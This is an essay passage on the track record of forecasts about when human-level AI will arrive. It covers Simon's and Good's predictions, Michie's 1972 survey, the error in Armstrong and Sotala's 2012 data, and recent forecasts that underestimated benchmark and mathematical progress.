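Worries about money have also led researchers to play down the urgency of AI's risks. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como, where ten researchers discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. They predicted serious risks but said it was too early to do anything about them. Powell calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to fears about funding.

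Journalists prefer a bold date to a wide range. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it, and the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". More recently, Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* records that the forecasters behind AI 2027 had to explain that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

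### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the most famous failed forecast. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and he was wrong by a wide margin. Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960.

After reading the original, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But his reason was comparative advantage, the principle that more gets done when each worker takes the job where they are least outmatched. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. People could therefore keep working even if machines were better at everything.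 The context makes Simon's forecast about employment more cautious, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do.

Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his estimate. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he said 1978, and in 1970 he said 1994, give or take ten years.

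Other researchers were more cautious. The 1972 survey that Michie published covered 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. (The figures total 101% because of rounding.) AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* treats the middle group's answer as "50 years", which is why some accounts say most respondents expected to wait at least that long. It also notes that Michie wrote very little about how the survey was done.

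In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Grace pointed out that almost three-quarters of these forecasts had not yet failed. The fifty years ended in 2022, before anyone could plausibly claim that hard AI existed, so the middle group was also too optimistic. The 42% who said more than 50 years were right. Their record is much better than Simon's, but a forecast of only "more than 50 years" gives no date that could turn out to be too early.

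### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this with 95 dated predictions made since 1950. They reduced each to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were spread over a similar range.

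About a third of the predictions fit the joke. They give little support to the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts were no different from laypeople's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data didn't record who was an expert. They had misread a column about how each forecaster reached the prediction, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecast rested on an expert's judgement rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both the supposed expert and lay groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about the data.

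Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's actual occupation:

| Forecasters | Predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, but people who worked on AI clearly expected hard AI much sooner than outsiders did, and AGI researchers expected it soonest. The difference doesn't show which group was more accurate. Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026, ten years after its authors had withdrawn it.

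The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in a closely related collection came from either the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. When a source reported many people's opinions, Armstrong counted only the median, so a survey of 67 people carried no more weight than one person's forecast. The record shows that some famous researchers were badly overconfident between about 1956 and 1973, but it is weaker evidence that researchers in general always expect too much.

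### Forecasts that were too late

Many recent forecasts have erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. By Naam's figure, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours, and METR added that model to its chart on 8 May. All three medians were apparently too low before the survey closed, although the measurement is close to the limit of what METR's tasks could support. The institute has concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

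A bigger surprise came in mathematics. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year later. Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem in 2012 to explain why forecasting is so difficult. They argued that people can estimate how long hard work will take but not when someone will have a new insight, and that nobody would know how to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved.

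AI 2027 initially made the opposite error. When its authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would have taken about 49 months and happened in spring 2029. By late 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030. Within a year, faster progress had led the group's forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Anyone who had pushed their forecast back by assuming that the 2025 pace would continue would have moved it in the wrong direction.

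Almost all other forecasters have moved their dates earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had done so in recent years and that none was especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that different methods agree on the direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters read each other's work and respond to the same new models, so they can easily all make the same mistake.

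### What a good record can tell us

Nobody can have a record of forecasting hard AI correctly until it arrives. Forecasters have records on near-term questions such as benchmark scores, but these records help to choose between two views of hard AI only if the views imply different answers to those questions.

On the Millennium Prize question, Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81%, while another quarter put it at around 30%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally before the Riemann proof should now favour the optimists by 81 to 30, or 73% to 27%. The proof is meaningful evidence for the optimists' view, but it is far from decisive.

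It also applies mainly to mathematics. An optimist about mathematics could still think that language models lack something needed to run a school or a hotel. If two people had both given 81%, but one expected hard AI in 2032 and the other in 2060, the proof would give you no reason to prefer either date. To compare their forecasts, you would need a question they disagree on that will be settled soon, such as whether a model will keep a small business profitable for a year without human help.
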